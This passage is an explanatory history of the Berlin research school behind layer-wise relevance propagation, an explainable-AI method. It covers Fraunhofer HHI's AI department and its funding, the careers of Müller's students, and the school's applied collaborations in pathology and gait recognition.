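Samek founded his machine learning group in 2014 at an institute known for video coding and communication networks, and for several years the group belonged to a video department. In their 2019 Clever Hans paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues called the department Video Coding and Analytics. By January 2020 it had been renamed Video Coding and Machine Learning, and Samek still led a group within it (Fraunhofer HHI, 2020).

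The group became a department in early 2021. Fraunhofer HHI's *Wojciech Samek appointed Professor of Machine Learning and Communication at TU Berlin* (2022) dates the change to 2021, and a notice of 24 March 2021 on BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Wojciech Samek* page already calls Samek head of the artificial intelligence department.

HHI's purpose was commercial as well as scientific. BIFOLD reported that the new department aimed to transfer more of HHI's research on explainable AI and neural network compression to industry. Samek said the department would work very closely with BIFOLD to make deep learning more explainable, reliable and efficient.

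According to Fraunhofer HHI (2024), Lapuschkin has led the explainable AI research group since 2021. He seems to share the job with Samek, whom Fraunhofer HHI also lists as a head. The group is one of three in the department.

Samek became a professor at TU Berlin on 1 May 2022, with a new group called Machine Learning and Communication. He continued to work at HHI, and his doctoral students there no longer had to rely on another professor at the university.

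AI has since moved up in the institute's structure. Fraunhofer HHI now groups its work into three core fields: video and artificial intelligence, communication and networks, and photonics (the technology of light).

### How a Fraunhofer department earns its money

BIFOLD's permanent budget covers a whole institute at the university. A Fraunhofer department's funding is less secure, because institutional funding pays for at most a third of the Fraunhofer Society's contract research. A department that costs €3 million a year and receives the maximum share would get €1 million in base funding and have to earn the other €2 million from companies and public grants. If a grant of €500,000 a year ended, the department would have to replace it or shrink.

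Base funding gives researchers some freedom to work on an idea before anyone else will pay for it. The rest of the money comes from customers or funding programmes. Fraunhofer HHI advertises the AI department as a partner for contract research and product development, and says its clients are companies of all sizes and government bodies.

The department's project list has 27 entries with start dates between July 2018 and October 2025. They include projects on lorry parking, railway operations, air quality, urban heat, and early warning of natural disasters. Only two entries have the word "explainable" in their short descriptions. These are *Quantifying Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, which ran from 2019 to 2021, and xJuRAG, a project on a system for lawyers that began in October 2025.

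Explainability research may have received money from more than these two grants, since a project on a medical scanner, for example, can also pay someone to find out what the scanner's model has learned. Such projects may well be where new explanation methods get their hardest tests. But the descriptions suggest that the department usually had to seek funding for explainability as part of something else.

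The department's workload grew quickly, from six listed projects running in January 2019 to 16 in December 2021. These counts are only a rough measure of growth, because HHI's list gives no funding amounts and includes two international focus groups that probably brought in little or no money. HHI created the new department in the middle of this expansion.

Most of the projects last two to four years, which can be too short for a doctorate, so a student may well need a second project to finish a thesis. A department with 16 projects running at once can move people between them more easily than a small group with two or three grants can.

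The department also received European money through TEMA, a project that runs from December 2022 to November 2026 and develops precise mapping and prediction for emergencies. Fraunhofer HHI introduced it as an EU project that uses AI to combat natural disasters.

### What compression and federated learning added

Besides explainability, the department has two main subjects, and both suit a communications institute. One is compressing neural networks. A network with 100 million 32-bit weights takes up 400 megabytes, which is a lot to send to a phone or store in a camera.

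Compression usually begins by rounding each weight to one of a small set of permitted values, which turns many weights into zero. A coding program then gives common values short codes and rare values longer ones. Suppose 90% of the weights round to zero and the other 10% are spread evenly over 16 values. Recording whether a weight is zero takes at least 0.47 bits on average. Each nonzero weight needs another 4 bits to identify its value, which adds 0.4 bits per weight on average. The total is about 0.87 bits per weight, which shrinks the file from 400 megabytes to about 11. The difficulty is rounding this heavily without making the network much less accurate.

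HHI had long worked on this kind of coding for video. Samek's department and the institute's video researchers developed DeepCABAC, named after a coding technique in widely used video standards. They also helped MPEG, the body behind many video and audio formats, develop an international standard for compressing neural networks.

Federated learning trains one model on many devices without collecting their data in one place. Each device improves the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. A central computer combines the changes and sends out a new version. This can take many rounds, and each message may be as large as the model itself, so better compression reduces traffic in every round.

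These subjects gave HHI reasons unrelated to heatmaps to expand its machine learning group. Companies can easily see the value of a smaller file, and an international standard gives an applied research institute a concrete result to show. In a 2022 BIFOLD interview, *I want to move beyond purely ‘Explaining’ AI*, Samek mentions 12 patent registrations from his collaborations with TU Berlin researchers, including Müller on explainability and Thomas Wiegand, HHI's director, on compression. Samek's professorship covers all three subjects, and its title includes communication but not explanation.

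Some of the research combines compression and explanation. In 2022 Daniel Becking, Dreyer, Samek, Lapuschkin and others presented ECQx, a compression method that uses relevance to decide which weights a network can do without. A small weight may matter a great deal to the output, and relevance can reveal this. But the department's growth doesn't measure the growth of explainability research, because some of the new money and staff were for compression and federated learning.

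### Which money paid for explainability?

Grants specifically for explainability came after LRP. The earliest entry on HHI's list that is clearly about making AI understandable is TraMeExCo, the "Transparent Medical Expert Companion", which ran from September 2018 to August 2021. The project on uncertainty in explanations followed in January 2019, more than three years after LRP was published. It was part of MATH+, a Berlin mathematics centre funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG).

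South Korea also funded work specifically on explainability. *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), by Jacob Kauffmann, Müller, Montavon, Samek and others, acknowledges two Korean government grants that supported Müller. One was for a graduate school of AI at Korea University. The other, numbered as a 2022 grant, was for technology to produce and verify "plug-and-play" explanations.

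BIFOLD itself is funding a project called FakeXplain from April 2024 to March 2027, with Samek as one of the partners, according to the project's web page, *BIFOLD Project*. The researchers compare several kinds of explanation, including ones that attribute a decision to parts of the input, and examine whether people find them meaningful and understandable.

According to Fraunhofer HHI's *More explainability for AI* (2024), the federal research ministry is providing €1.39 million from October 2024 to September 2027 for REFRAME, a project on the explainability and reliability of large image models. HHI shares the project with the University of Wuppertal and an agricultural research institute. The budget also covers adapting models to new tasks with little data, so only part of it goes to explainability. BIFOLD will receive €66 million, also over three years.

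The scientific contact for REFRAME is Anna Hilsmann, who heads HHI's Vision and Imaging Technologies department. The project's funding therefore shows that other parts of the institute had taken up explainability, but it isn't evidence that Samek's department grew.

Funding statements in the school's main papers also show who paid. One of these papers is *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which describes SemanticLens, a method for searching inside a model.

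| Paper | Funders named | A grant for explainability by name? |
|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues (LRP, 2015) | Federal research and economics ministries, PROSEC, BK21, Human Frontier Science Program, TU Berlin | No |
| Lapuschkin and colleagues (Clever Hans, 2019) | Federal research ministry, in Fraunhofer's publication record | Not specified |
| Achtibat and colleagues (Concept Relevance Propagation, 2023) | None in the preprint | – |
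| *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) | None in the preprint | – |
| *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025) | Federal research ministry, DFG, South Korean government | Yes, from South Korea |

Preprints often leave out funding details that journals later ask for, so the blank entries don't mean the research was unfunded. Achtibat and colleagues credit Lapuschkin, Samek and Wiegand with obtaining the money for their work. In 2015 a project outside explainability paid Lapuschkin's salary. Less than a decade later, he was helping to raise money for other people's research on explanations, which is better evidence of a continuing school than his job title.

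Long funding statements also need some caution, because the group may carry lists of grants over from one paper to the next. A grant's appearance in such a list is therefore weak evidence that it paid for that paper. The 2025 paper by Kauffmann and others lists six federal grant numbers or groups of numbers. One belongs to the BBDC and dates from 2014, and another appears to be the brain-computer interface grant that supported Samek before LRP came out. Neither is likely to have paid for much of a study published in 2025.

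The federal research ministry has been the most constant funder. It supported Samek and the BBDC in 2015, the Clever Hans paper in 2019 and the 2025 paper on models without labels. It also paid for BIFOLD until the state of Berlin took over half of the cost. The DFG supported Samek earlier, with a scholarship from one of its research training groups in 2010, according to BIFOLD. It also supported the 2025 paper through MATH+ and a research unit called DeSBi.

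On 18 March 2026 the DFG also gave Müller, the school's founder, his largest personal award, a Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize. It is Germany's most prestigious research award and comes with €2.5 million. BIFOLD's *Fundamental research shaping modern AI* attributes the prize to his decades of fundamental work on AI and its uses in the natural sciences. That work includes research on explainability, kernel methods and neural networks.

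The €2.5 million prize is worth about as much as BIFOLD receives in six weeks, but Müller can decide how to spend it. He plans to use part of it to connect AI models for quantum chemistry with laboratory experiments. He also wants to combine tissue images with protein and radiology data in medical models. Neither plan is mainly about explanations, so the prize should not be counted as LRP funding.

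## Who trained whom, and where did the students go?

Müller had been training researchers for about 20 years when LRP came out. TU Berlin's *Meet the Group* lists more than 100 former members of his group, including some from the mid-1990s, when the group was part of GMD FIRST. Two of the early postdocs, Bernhard Schölkopf and Alex Smola, became leading researchers on kernel methods. In 1998 they and Müller published kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a dataset by using a kernel to measure how similar the examples are.

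Schölkopf founded a school of his own. In 2001 he set up a department at a Max Planck institute in Tübingen, and in 2005 he began to turn from kernels to the study of cause and effect. His doctoral students include Ulrike von Luxburg and Stefanie Jegelka. At least two other members of Müller's group, Gunnar Rätsch and Stefan Harmeling, also went to Max Planck in Tübingen. To found schools of their own, the LRP group's students would have to start groups elsewhere and give their own students new questions.

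### What do the "29 professors" count?

By 2017, 29 of Müller's former doctoral or postdoctoral researchers had reportedly become full professors. The figure isn't limited to explainability, so it presumably covers everything his group worked on, including brain-computer interfaces and computer security. It can also include people whose doctorates someone else supervised. Schölkopf, for example, would count as a former postdoc, although he received his doctorate from TU Berlin in 1997 under Stefan Jähnichen and Vladimir Vapnik, nine years before Müller had a chair there.

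The university's list of former members doesn't confirm the figure of 29. It gives 14 of them the title of professor, but two of these came to Berlin as guest professors, and four others are assistant or associate professors. Of the remaining eight, Samek and Montavon became professors only after 2017. But the list is out of date, since it still gives Schölkopf and Binder only as "Dr." The true number may well be 29, but checking it would require a list of names.

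Even if the figure is right, we can learn little about LRP from it, because a student who began a doctorate on LRP in 2015 is unlikely to have finished by 2017, let alone become a full professor. The 29 are evidence that Müller was good at training academics before explainability became a large part of his group's work.

### Doctorates in explainability

The table covers 15 people who have worked on explanations in Müller's or Samek's group. "Yes" means a staff list gives the person a doctoral title or a postdoctoral post. An empty cell means only that the information is missing.

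| Name | Doctorate | Workplace during the doctorate | Latest listed post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Binder | 2013, under Müller | | Professor, Leipzig University |
| Grégoire Montavon | 2013, under Müller | TU Berlin | Professor, Charité |
| Sebastian Lapuschkin | Yes | TU Berlin, Fraunhofer HHI | Joint group head, Fraunhofer HHI |
| Maximilian Alber | Yes | TU Berlin | Aignostics |
| Christopher Anders | Yes | TU Berlin | RIKEN AIP, Japan |
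| Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski | Yes | TU Berlin | |
| Jacob Kauffmann, Oliver Eberle, Simon Leszek (formerly Letzgus), Thomas Schnake | Yes | | Postdocs, TU Berlin |
| Leila Arras | In progress in October 2025 | Fraunhofer HHI | Fraunhofer HHI |
| Reduan Achtibat, Maximilian Dreyer, Frederik Pahde, Leander Weber | No title listed in March 2026 | | Fraunhofer HHI |

At least three of LRP's developers wrote their theses on other subjects. Binder's was "Bag of machine learning concepts for visual concept recognition in images", Montavon's was about how networks represent a task, and Samek's was about filtering brain signals. Müller's group trained them in machine learning generally, and they worked on explanation afterwards or as a side project.

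Many of today's students work on explanation from the start of their doctorates. In December 2025, 23 of the 50 doctoral researchers in Müller's group listed explainable AI among their topics. The label is broad, and some of these students may never use LRP. The explainable AI group at Fraunhofer HHI is also mostly junior. Of its 26 members besides Samek and Lapuschkin, only René Pascal Klausen had a doctoral title in March 2026.

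Many graduates go into industry. Ten people, for example, wrote the 2019 journal article on iNNvestigate, a software package for explaining neural networks. Three of them, Alber, Miriam Hägele and Philipp Seegerer, moved to Aignostics, a Berlin company that develops AI for pathology. A fourth, Kristof Schütt, went to the drug company Pfizer. Four others, Müller, Samek, Montavon and Lapuschkin, had earlier co-written the LRP paper and still lead academic groups in Berlin.

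These moves may well have helped the method reach hospitals and laboratories. But companies can't award doctorates, so a researcher who leaves for industry usually stops training new researchers, which is a loss for a research school even if that person keeps working on explanations.

### Lapuschkin: from first author to group head

Lapuschkin's earliest listed paper is a 2014 preprint on detecting anomalies in cloud applications. He published it under the name Sebastian Bach with Guido Schwenk, another member of Müller's group. The subject fits PROSEC, the project that paid his salary while he worked on LRP.

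TU Berlin still lists Sebastian Lapuschkin under his old name, Sebastian Bach, as a former doctoral researcher who moved to HHI. He gave addresses at both institutions in the LRP paper, but only HHI in a November 2016 paper by Samek and colleagues. His four co-authors on the later paper were Samek, also at HHI, Montavon and Müller at TU Berlin, and Binder in Singapore.

The order of authors on Lapuschkin's papers shows his change of role. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who guided it. The list of his publications at Fraunhofer HHI, which runs to 2023, includes six papers with him as first author, from the LRP paper in 2015 to the Clever Hans study in 2019, and none after that.

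From 2020 Lapuschkin is regularly the last author. One of the first of these papers, led by Maximilian Kohlbrenner, was about best practice in applying LRP. Others, led by Anders, were about finding and removing Clever Hans behaviour in models. Anders worked at TU Berlin and Lapuschkin at HHI, so Lapuschkin seems to have guided a researcher at the other institution. He was already doing a supervisor's work about a year before he became head of the explainable AI group in 2021.

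Achtibat, Dreyer, Pahde and Weber then took over as first authors. Two of them seem to have since begun guiding others, judging by Fraunhofer HHI's list of Samek's publications. Weber is last author of a 2025 preprint on using relevance to decide which inputs to hide from a network during training. Achtibat is last author of the 2026 preprint *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, after both Samek and Lapuschkin. Author order is weak evidence because teams follow different customs, but two senior researchers are unlikely to have put a junior colleague last by accident.

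In his post outside the university, Lapuschkin can lead a group and supervise its students from day to day, but a Fraunhofer student still needs a university professor for the doctorate. HHI lists Lapuschkin as "Dr.", without a professor's title. The professor for most of his students is now presumably Samek.

### Montavon: from kernels to cardiology

Montavon came to Berlin after completing a master's degree in communication systems at EPFL in Lausanne in 2009. He defended his doctoral thesis on 29 October 2013, less than seven months before PLOS ONE received the LRP paper. The referees were Müller and two prominent deep learning researchers from outside Berlin, Yoshua Bengio and Léon Bottou.

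In his doctoral thesis, *On Layer-Wise Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (2013), Montavon credits Müller with the overall idea. He also thanks Mikio Braun, a postdoc in the group, and the chemist Anatole von Lilienfeld for advising him. A Nokia scholarship paid for his first year, TU Berlin extended this funding with a stipend, and a DFG grant covered the second part of his doctorate.

The thesis is a good example of how methods pass from one generation to the next. Montavon wanted to measure how a network simplifies a task from layer to layer, and he did it with the kernel method that Schölkopf, Smola and Müller had published 15 years earlier. He first defines a kernel at each layer:

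k_l(x, x′) = k_RBF(f_l(…f_1(x)), f_l(…f_1(x′)))

Here f_1 to f_l are the network's first l layers, and k_RBF is the Gaussian kernel. Two inputs count as similar at layer l if the network has turned them into similar activations by that point. Montavon puts the kernel's values for all pairs of examples into a matrix K and solves

K·u = λ·u

Each solution u assigns one number to every example, and solutions with a larger λ account for more of the variation in the data. Montavon then measures how strongly each solution correlates with the labels the network has to predict.

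The last step relies on a 2008 finding by Braun and others that, if a task is smooth enough, the information about the labels sits in a limited number of leading patterns and the rest is essentially noise. The number of useful patterns at a layer is the task's dimensionality there. If the labels depend on 50 patterns in the raw pixels but only five after the third layer, the first three layers have made the task much simpler, and a simple classifier could probably finish it.

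Montavon found that noise and dimensionality fell from layer to layer in trained networks. He also found that noise in the learning process could disrupt this decline and keep very sophisticated deep models from emerging. Another chapter of the thesis uses neural networks to predict the electronic properties of molecules. In 2013 he, Braun, Müller and Tammo Krueger published an article on kernel methods with "explanation" in its subtitle, so he was working on explanation before the group submitted the LRP paper.

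After his doctorate, Montavon stayed with Müller for more than 11 years. Inria, the French computer science institute, described him in 2017 as a research associate in Müller's group, and he later became one of the group's senior research leads. He was also a guest professor from 2022 to 2025, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Grégoire Montavon*.

On 1 April 2025 Montavon took up a professorship at Charité and started a group called Explainable Machine Learning in Medicine, which belongs to the German Heart Center there. BIFOLD reported that two more researchers would join in the first few months. The group started with three medical projects:

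- extracting markers from large cancer datasets, with researchers in Munich and Essen
- finding the clinical variables that predict how heart patients will fare
- inferring how large networks of genes regulate one another, with Berlin's Max Delbrück Center

He said he wanted explanations to be "informative and actionable for medical experts". The LRP paper had a different aim, which was to show what a classifier relied on, whether or not anyone could act on it. A cardiologist may have little use for a faithful heatmap if it highlights something no treatment can change.

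Montavon still works on relevance, though. According to BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Grégoire Montavon*, he co-authored a May 2026 preprint that proposes a "normalized relevance measure" as a common framework for explaining what happens inside networks. The first author, Ping Xiong, is a doctoral researcher in Müller's group, and Schnake and Müller are also co-authors. But in July 2026 Montavon also published with heart specialists, and without Müller, on predicting complications in patients with a narrowed aorta.

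Montavon is partly independent of Müller. He has his own group, subject and medical partners, but he holds one of BIFOLD's professorships at Charité, and Müller is one of BIFOLD's two directors. When Montavon took the post, he also planned to continue his basic research with TU Berlin and HHI.

### Binder: the one who left Berlin

Binder studied mathematics at Berlin's Humboldt University and took his doctorate under Müller in 2013. He was a postdoc in the group until 2015. Since then he has worked at five universities in three countries:

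| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Assistant professor, Singapore University of Technology and Design | 2015–2020 |
| Faculty member, University of Oslo | About a year, around 2020–2021 |
| Associate professor, Singapore Institute of Technology | From 2021 |
| Professor, Magdeburg | From April 2024 |
| Professor of multimodal machine learning, Leipzig | From October 2025 |

Accounts of Alexander Binder's career differ on when he worked in Oslo. *Explaining the Black Box* (2025), the announcement of his Leipzig appointment, places Oslo before his first Singapore post, while OVGU Magdeburg's *Prof. Dr. Alexander Binder* places it between his two Singapore posts. The Magdeburg account is almost certainly right, because BIFOLD described him as a professor in Oslo in February 2021. His time there probably explains why HHI credits the University of Oslo with LRP.

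Binder kept working on relevance propagation after he left Berlin. He considers his first post in Singapore very important for his career and says he wrote many fundamental papers there on LRP and outlier detection. Between 2020 and 2022 he was last author of five papers led by J. Sun or G. S. W. Goh, with Samek and Lapuschkin as co-authors. Sun used LRP to improve image-captioning networks, and used explanations to train classifiers that learn a category from very few examples. Goh worked on Integrated Gradients, a competing method. Sun and Goh were probably Binder's students or junior researchers, which would make him the clearest case of an LRP author training people outside Berlin.

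He also kept working with students in Berlin. In 2020 he was last author of Hägele's paper on explaining classifiers of tissue images, written while she was a doctoral researcher at TU Berlin. The subject goes back to the group's first patent application.

In Magdeburg, Binder was still developing methods that score each pixel's contribution to a prediction. In one of his examples, a vision transformer recognises a dog's breed mostly from its head. Binder says this is because the body doesn't distinguish the breeds in ImageNet. For a starfish, the whole animal matters. At Leipzig he is extending this research to models that combine text, images, sound and other data. His profile at ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, also lists explainable AI among his subjects.

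Frequent moves make it hard to build a lasting group. Binder started one in Magdeburg and left after about a year and a half, well before a new doctoral student could normally finish. At Leipzig he has another chance, with a new team and a lecture course he designed. It is too early to say whether students there will take up LRP.

### Groups that work on other questions

Müller's group produced professors in several fields, but most of them never belonged to the relevance-propagation school. Among these, Benjamin Blankertz has a chair in neurotechnology at TU Berlin, and Konrad Rieck has one in machine learning and security there and at BIFOLD. Marius Kloft, also outside the school, worked with Binder and Samek on the 2011 photo contest and became a professor in Kaiserslautern.

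Marina Höhne is closer to the school. In 2023 she was last author of two papers led by Anna Hedström, with Samek and Lapuschkin among the co-authors. One presents Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations. The other is about how to identify reliable evaluation methods. Both papers continue research that began with pixel flipping in the LRP paper, but Höhne and Hedström study explanations in general rather than how to propagate relevance.

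The two papers show that researchers can share the school's questions without favouring its method, but they are not enough to conclude that Höhne's group has abandoned LRP. Quantus is a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, so it has to be open to many of them, including LRP's competitors. At least one of its co-authors, Dilyara Bareeva, is now in the explainable AI group at HHI.

### How far does the school still depend on Müller and Samek?

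HHI and BIFOLD's 2025 account of explainable AI's history credits LRP to a team led by Müller and Samek (BIFOLD published it too). Lapuschkin's publications allow a rough check on how much the later research has depended on the two of them. The table counts everything on his list from 2015 to 2023, including preprints and workshop papers:

| Years | Papers | With Müller | With Samek | First author had signed the LRP paper |
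|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| 2020–2022 | 23 | 7 | 20 | 1 |
| 2023 | 15 | 1 | 13 | 1 |

Müller co-wrote all of Lapuschkin's papers in the first five years and almost none in 2023. Over the same period, younger researchers replaced the founders as first authors. The HHI group therefore no longer depends on Müller to produce research, which is good evidence that a second centre has formed.

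It still seems to need Samek, who co-wrote 53 of the 58 papers. His name may appear so often partly because he heads a department, and department heads often sign papers for which they raised the money or set the direction. Of the five papers without him, two are about eye movements and one is about muscle activity. A 2022 paper by Franz Motzkus, Weber and Lapuschkin on making explanations more reliable is the closest to the school's central problems. Lapuschkin can evidently do such research without Samek, though he rarely does.

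These figures leave out anything Montavon or Binder published without Lapuschkin, so they probably overstate how much of the school's research involves HHI.

Like Müller himself, four people trained in his group clearly lead research on explanations: Samek, Lapuschkin, Montavon and Binder. Only Binder works outside Berlin. All four are a second generation in the sense that they came through Müller's group. But they also co-wrote the LRP paper, so their work can't show that the method has lasted beyond its inventors.

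That would take group leaders who learned LRP from the people who introduced it. None of the other people in the table of doctorates is listed as heading a group. Höhne may already be an exception, depending on how much of her training and research counts as part of the school. Weber and Achtibat are further signs that this is possible, but both still work in the department that Samek heads.

The school's largest remaining dependence on Müller is his chair at TU Berlin. He was born in December 1964, and German professors usually retire in their late sixties, so the university will probably have to replace him within the next decade. His successor may have no interest in explanations, and some of the 23 doctoral places now connected with them could go to other topics. Samek, Montavon and Binder could still supervise doctorates as professors. In early 2021, only Binder had a professorship among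 the four founders Müller trained, and it was in Oslo.

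## Who were the collaborators, and what did each side gain?

The partnership with pathology is older than LRP. Frederick Klauschen of Charité, who had studied physics as well as medicine, was one of the inventors on the 2011 patent application for heatmaps of tissue. By 2020 he was deputy director of the hospital's pathology institute.

### What pathologists needed

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining stained tissue slices under a microscope. Klauschen said in a press release from Aignostics (2020), the company he co-founded, that pathologists are excellent at judging the overall appearance of a single sample. He thought AI was better suited to measuring individual features in a standardised way and finding correlations in large collections of samples.

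A hospital can hardly use such measurements if nobody there can check what they are based on. Machine learning researchers usually know only the basics of medicine, so they may not notice when a network relies on a meaningless detail. Pathologists ignore such details automatically and may not expect a network to use them. With a heatmap, both can examine together what the network relied on.

The other problem is that marking every cell in an image takes an expert a long time, so most training data has one label for a whole piece of tissue. A network trained on these labels gives one answer per piece, but its heatmap also contains information about single cells.

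### Heatmaps of three cancers

In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020), Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues tested how useful such heatmaps are. The team included Klauschen, Müller, Samek, Lapuschkin and Binder. They took images of three cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and a pathologist marked regions with and without tumour. The researchers cut these regions into patches of 200 by 200 pixels and trained a separate network for each cancer.

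| Cancer | Cases | Patches | Patches with tumour | F1 score | Single cells labelled for the heatmap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 38 | 26,746 | 71.6% | 0.87 | 3,961 |
| Breast | 72 | 2,748 | 84.0% | 0.95 | 1,803 |
| Lung | 39 | 13,165 | 36.5% | 0.90 | 2,722 |

The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms in one number, and a perfect classifier scores 1. All three networks scored well on patients they hadn't seen in training.

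The team made the heatmaps with the epsilon rule in the last layer and the alpha-beta rule (α = 1, β = 0) in the layers below it. Relevance fell mainly on cell nuclei, nuclear membranes and the surrounding cytoplasm, which makes medical sense. But Sixt and colleagues had found that with such a mixture of rules, the upper layers of VGG-16 only made whole regions brighter or darker. If the same is true of this network, the fine detail inside a cell is weaker evidence than the contrast between cells.

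The team measured that contrast on five larger images per cancer. A pathologist labelled the cells, and the team averaged the positive relevance in a small circle around each cell. They then calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer cell has more relevance than a randomly chosen healthy structure. All three networks scored clearly above 0.5, the score for random heatmaps.

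Melanoma had the weakest result because, as the heatmaps showed, the network had given a little positive relevance to immune cells that had moved into the tumour in two of the five images. Without these two images, the AUC rose to 0.94. Immune cells often accompany a tumour, so a network can classify many patches correctly by partly relying on them, but it might then mistake inflamed, cancer-free tissue for a tumour, a risk that was not visible in the F1 score of 0.87.

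Testing heatmaps with the AUC assumes that a good network uses every cancer cell in the image, so a low value could mean either that the network is poor or that the heatmap misrepresents it.

### Three deliberate flaws

Hägele and colleagues also trained networks on data with known flaws, to see whether the heatmaps would expose them.

The first dataset had 2,116 images of breast tissue whose labels depended only on the cell in the middle. The network learned to focus on the centre and sometimes missed cancer cells elsewhere. It still did well on the test images, because they had the same flaw. When the team trained another network on randomly placed crops, relevance spread more evenly. The AUC on separate, fully labelled images improved by 5%, though the team calls this a trend and the result rests on seven images.

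Next, the team put a coloured square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every patch with cancer. Each patch had 40,000 pixels, and the square was hardly visible in some of them. The network reached 100% accuracy on test images, but its heatmaps showed that it relied on the corner, which the accuracy alone would not have revealed.

The last flaw was an omission from the training data. Human annotators may leave out dead tissue (necrosis) because it doesn't help to distinguish cancer from healthy cells. When the team left it out of the melanoma data, the network classified large areas of dead tissue as cancer. On five test images, about half of the necrotic areas had positive relevance on average. A network trained with examples of necrosis didn't do this.

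In each case, a heatmap of one or a few affected images was enough to see the problem. Finding it from accuracy figures would have required a second labelled dataset without the flaw, which is expensive in medicine. But the team had planted or chosen all three flaws, so it knew what to look for. The immune cells in the melanoma images are better evidence that heatmaps can reveal something unexpected.

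Another experiment tested a trade-off that hospitals face between missed cancers and false alarms. When the team raised the share of cancer patches in each training batch from 50% to 80%, the melanoma network found 92% of the cancer patches instead of 88%, but only 95% of its alarms were correct, down from 97%. The F1 score barely changed, from 0.92 to 0.93, while the heatmaps shifted visibly towards positive relevance. Someone searching lymph nodes for tiny metastases would probably prefer the network that misses fewer cancer patches.

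The study changed little about LRP itself, because it used existing rules and software. Hägele and colleagues write that the benefits should apply to any method with sufficiently fine heatmaps. The collaboration had changed the method much earlier, when the wish to see which cells had produced a score led to the first patent application. By 2020 it was also giving the Berlin researchers expert labels for 8,486 cells, against which they could check their heatmaps. They also learned about a limit of heatmaps. Pathologists judge how cells are arranged, but a heatmap has no clear way to show that an arrangement mattered.

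### Aignostics

Klauschen, Viktor Matyas and Maximilian Alber, a former member of Müller's group, worked with Müller to turn this research into a company, Aignostics. The project entered the Berlin Institute of Health's Digital Health Accelerator in 2018, and Charité spun it out as a company in early 2020, according to Wellington Partners' *Aignostics AI-powered precision diagnostics for pathology*. These two events account for the different founding dates in other sources, which are 2020 in BIH Digital Health Accelerator's *aignostics* and 2018 in Aignostics (2024).

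Aignostics had twelve employees in April 2020, according to BIH Digital Health Accelerator (2020), and now has more than 100. In August 2020 it raised €5 million from investors led by the venture fund of the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. It raised another $34 million in October 2024. Ascenion, which helps Charité commercialise research, reports that the investment firm ATHOS led the 2024 round and that Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, also invested.

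At first, explanation was central to the company's pitch. The accelerator's page describes LRP as the patented technology behind the product. In the 2020 press release, Alber said that a model could be trained on tissue from patients who had and hadn't responded to a therapy, then used to show which features distinguish the two groups. Klauschen hoped to find new biomarkers this way, measurable signs that predict whether a treatment will work. Finding biomarkers goes further than checking a classifier, because any biomarker a heatmap suggests still has to be confirmed in a study of patients.

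Charité's pathologists had a say in the software. In BIH at Charité's *Precise diagnostics with AI*, Klauschen said that he used the software every day, so he could see at once what needed improving. The accelerator also states that the product is more accurate and faster than manual assessment, but gives no figures.

Aignostics now seems to sell its technology more on size than on explanation. *Aignostics Announces New State-of-the-Art Pathology Foundation Model* (Goodpaster, 2026) describes Atlas 2, a general-purpose model for tissue images that the company built with Mayo Clinic, LMU Munich and Charité. The model has about 2 billion parameters and was trained on more than 5 million slide images. The company says Atlas 2 has the highest average performance on 80 public benchmarks. In September 2026, Aignostics opened early access to PathoSearch, which lets users search for pathology cases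 with a screenshot (Aignostics, 2026).

In October 2026 Aignostics launched HETA Clinical, a set of four tools for pathology laboratories. In its headline, the company promises faster work and fewer failed molecular tests. But EconoTimes' *Aignostics Launches HETA Clinical Tools Without Test-Outcome Data* (2026) reports that the tools are for research only, and that the preprint on the underlying platform measured how well it classifies cells, not whether fewer tests fail. It is unclear how much any of these products still uses LRP.

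### Recognising people by their walk

Wolfgang Schöllhorn's group at the University of Mainz studies human movement. Clinicians who analyse a patient's walk usually pick a few measurements in advance, such as speed or step length, and discard the rest of the recording. Earlier studies had shown that a computer can recognise people from complete recordings of their walk, but had not shown what makes each person's walk distinctive.

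Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018) used LRP to study what distinguishes one person's walk from another's in *Explaining the Unique Nature of Individual Gait Patterns with Deep Learning*, which appeared in Scientific Reports in 2019. They asked 57 healthy young adults to walk 10 metres barefoot 20 times each. Ten infrared cameras recorded joint angles, and two plates in the floor measured the forces under the feet. The researchers then tested whether several models could identify the walker from these measurements, and used LRP to calculate the relevance of each measurement at each moment of the stride.

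| Model | Accuracy from forces | Accuracy from joint angles | Variation in relevance (joint angles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network | 95.4% | 100.0% | 4.27 |
| Linear SVM | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.56 |
| Convolutional network (CNN-A) | 99.1% | 100.0% | 0.56 |

The last column shows how much relevance varied between recordings of the same person, relative to its size. All three models recognised everyone from the full set of joint angles, but the linear network's relevance varied more than seven times as much as that of the others, which suggests that it relied on less stable features. It was also by far the most sensitive to noise that the team added to the force data.

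The linear SVM, a much older and simpler model, did about as well as the deep networks on accuracy, robustness to noise and the stability of its explanations. These results therefore don't support very well the advantages that Horst and colleagues see in deep networks. The study does show that two equally accurate models can differ greatly in how reliable their explanations are.

The movement scientists were probably more interested in the explanations for individual people. The model recognised one participant by the vertical force at about 90% of the stride. Another was the only participant shown whom it recognised mainly while the foot was in the air, from a pronounced bend of the ankle. Relevance also tended to fall on the left and right sides of the body at the same points in the stride, although the models had no information about anatomy. This suggests that symmetry between the legs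 matters, which analysts can easily miss if they pick single measurements in advance.

Horst and colleagues suggest that therapists could use such profiles to choose exercises, shoes or insoles. That is still speculative, because all participants were healthy, the models had to recognise people rather than diseases, and an unusual ankle movement may be harmless.

The Mainz study applied LRP without changing it, but it gave the Berlin researchers 20 recordings of the same thing, which is rare with photographs. They could use these to check whether explanations stay the same when they should.

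### Astronomy textbooks, 1472 to 1650

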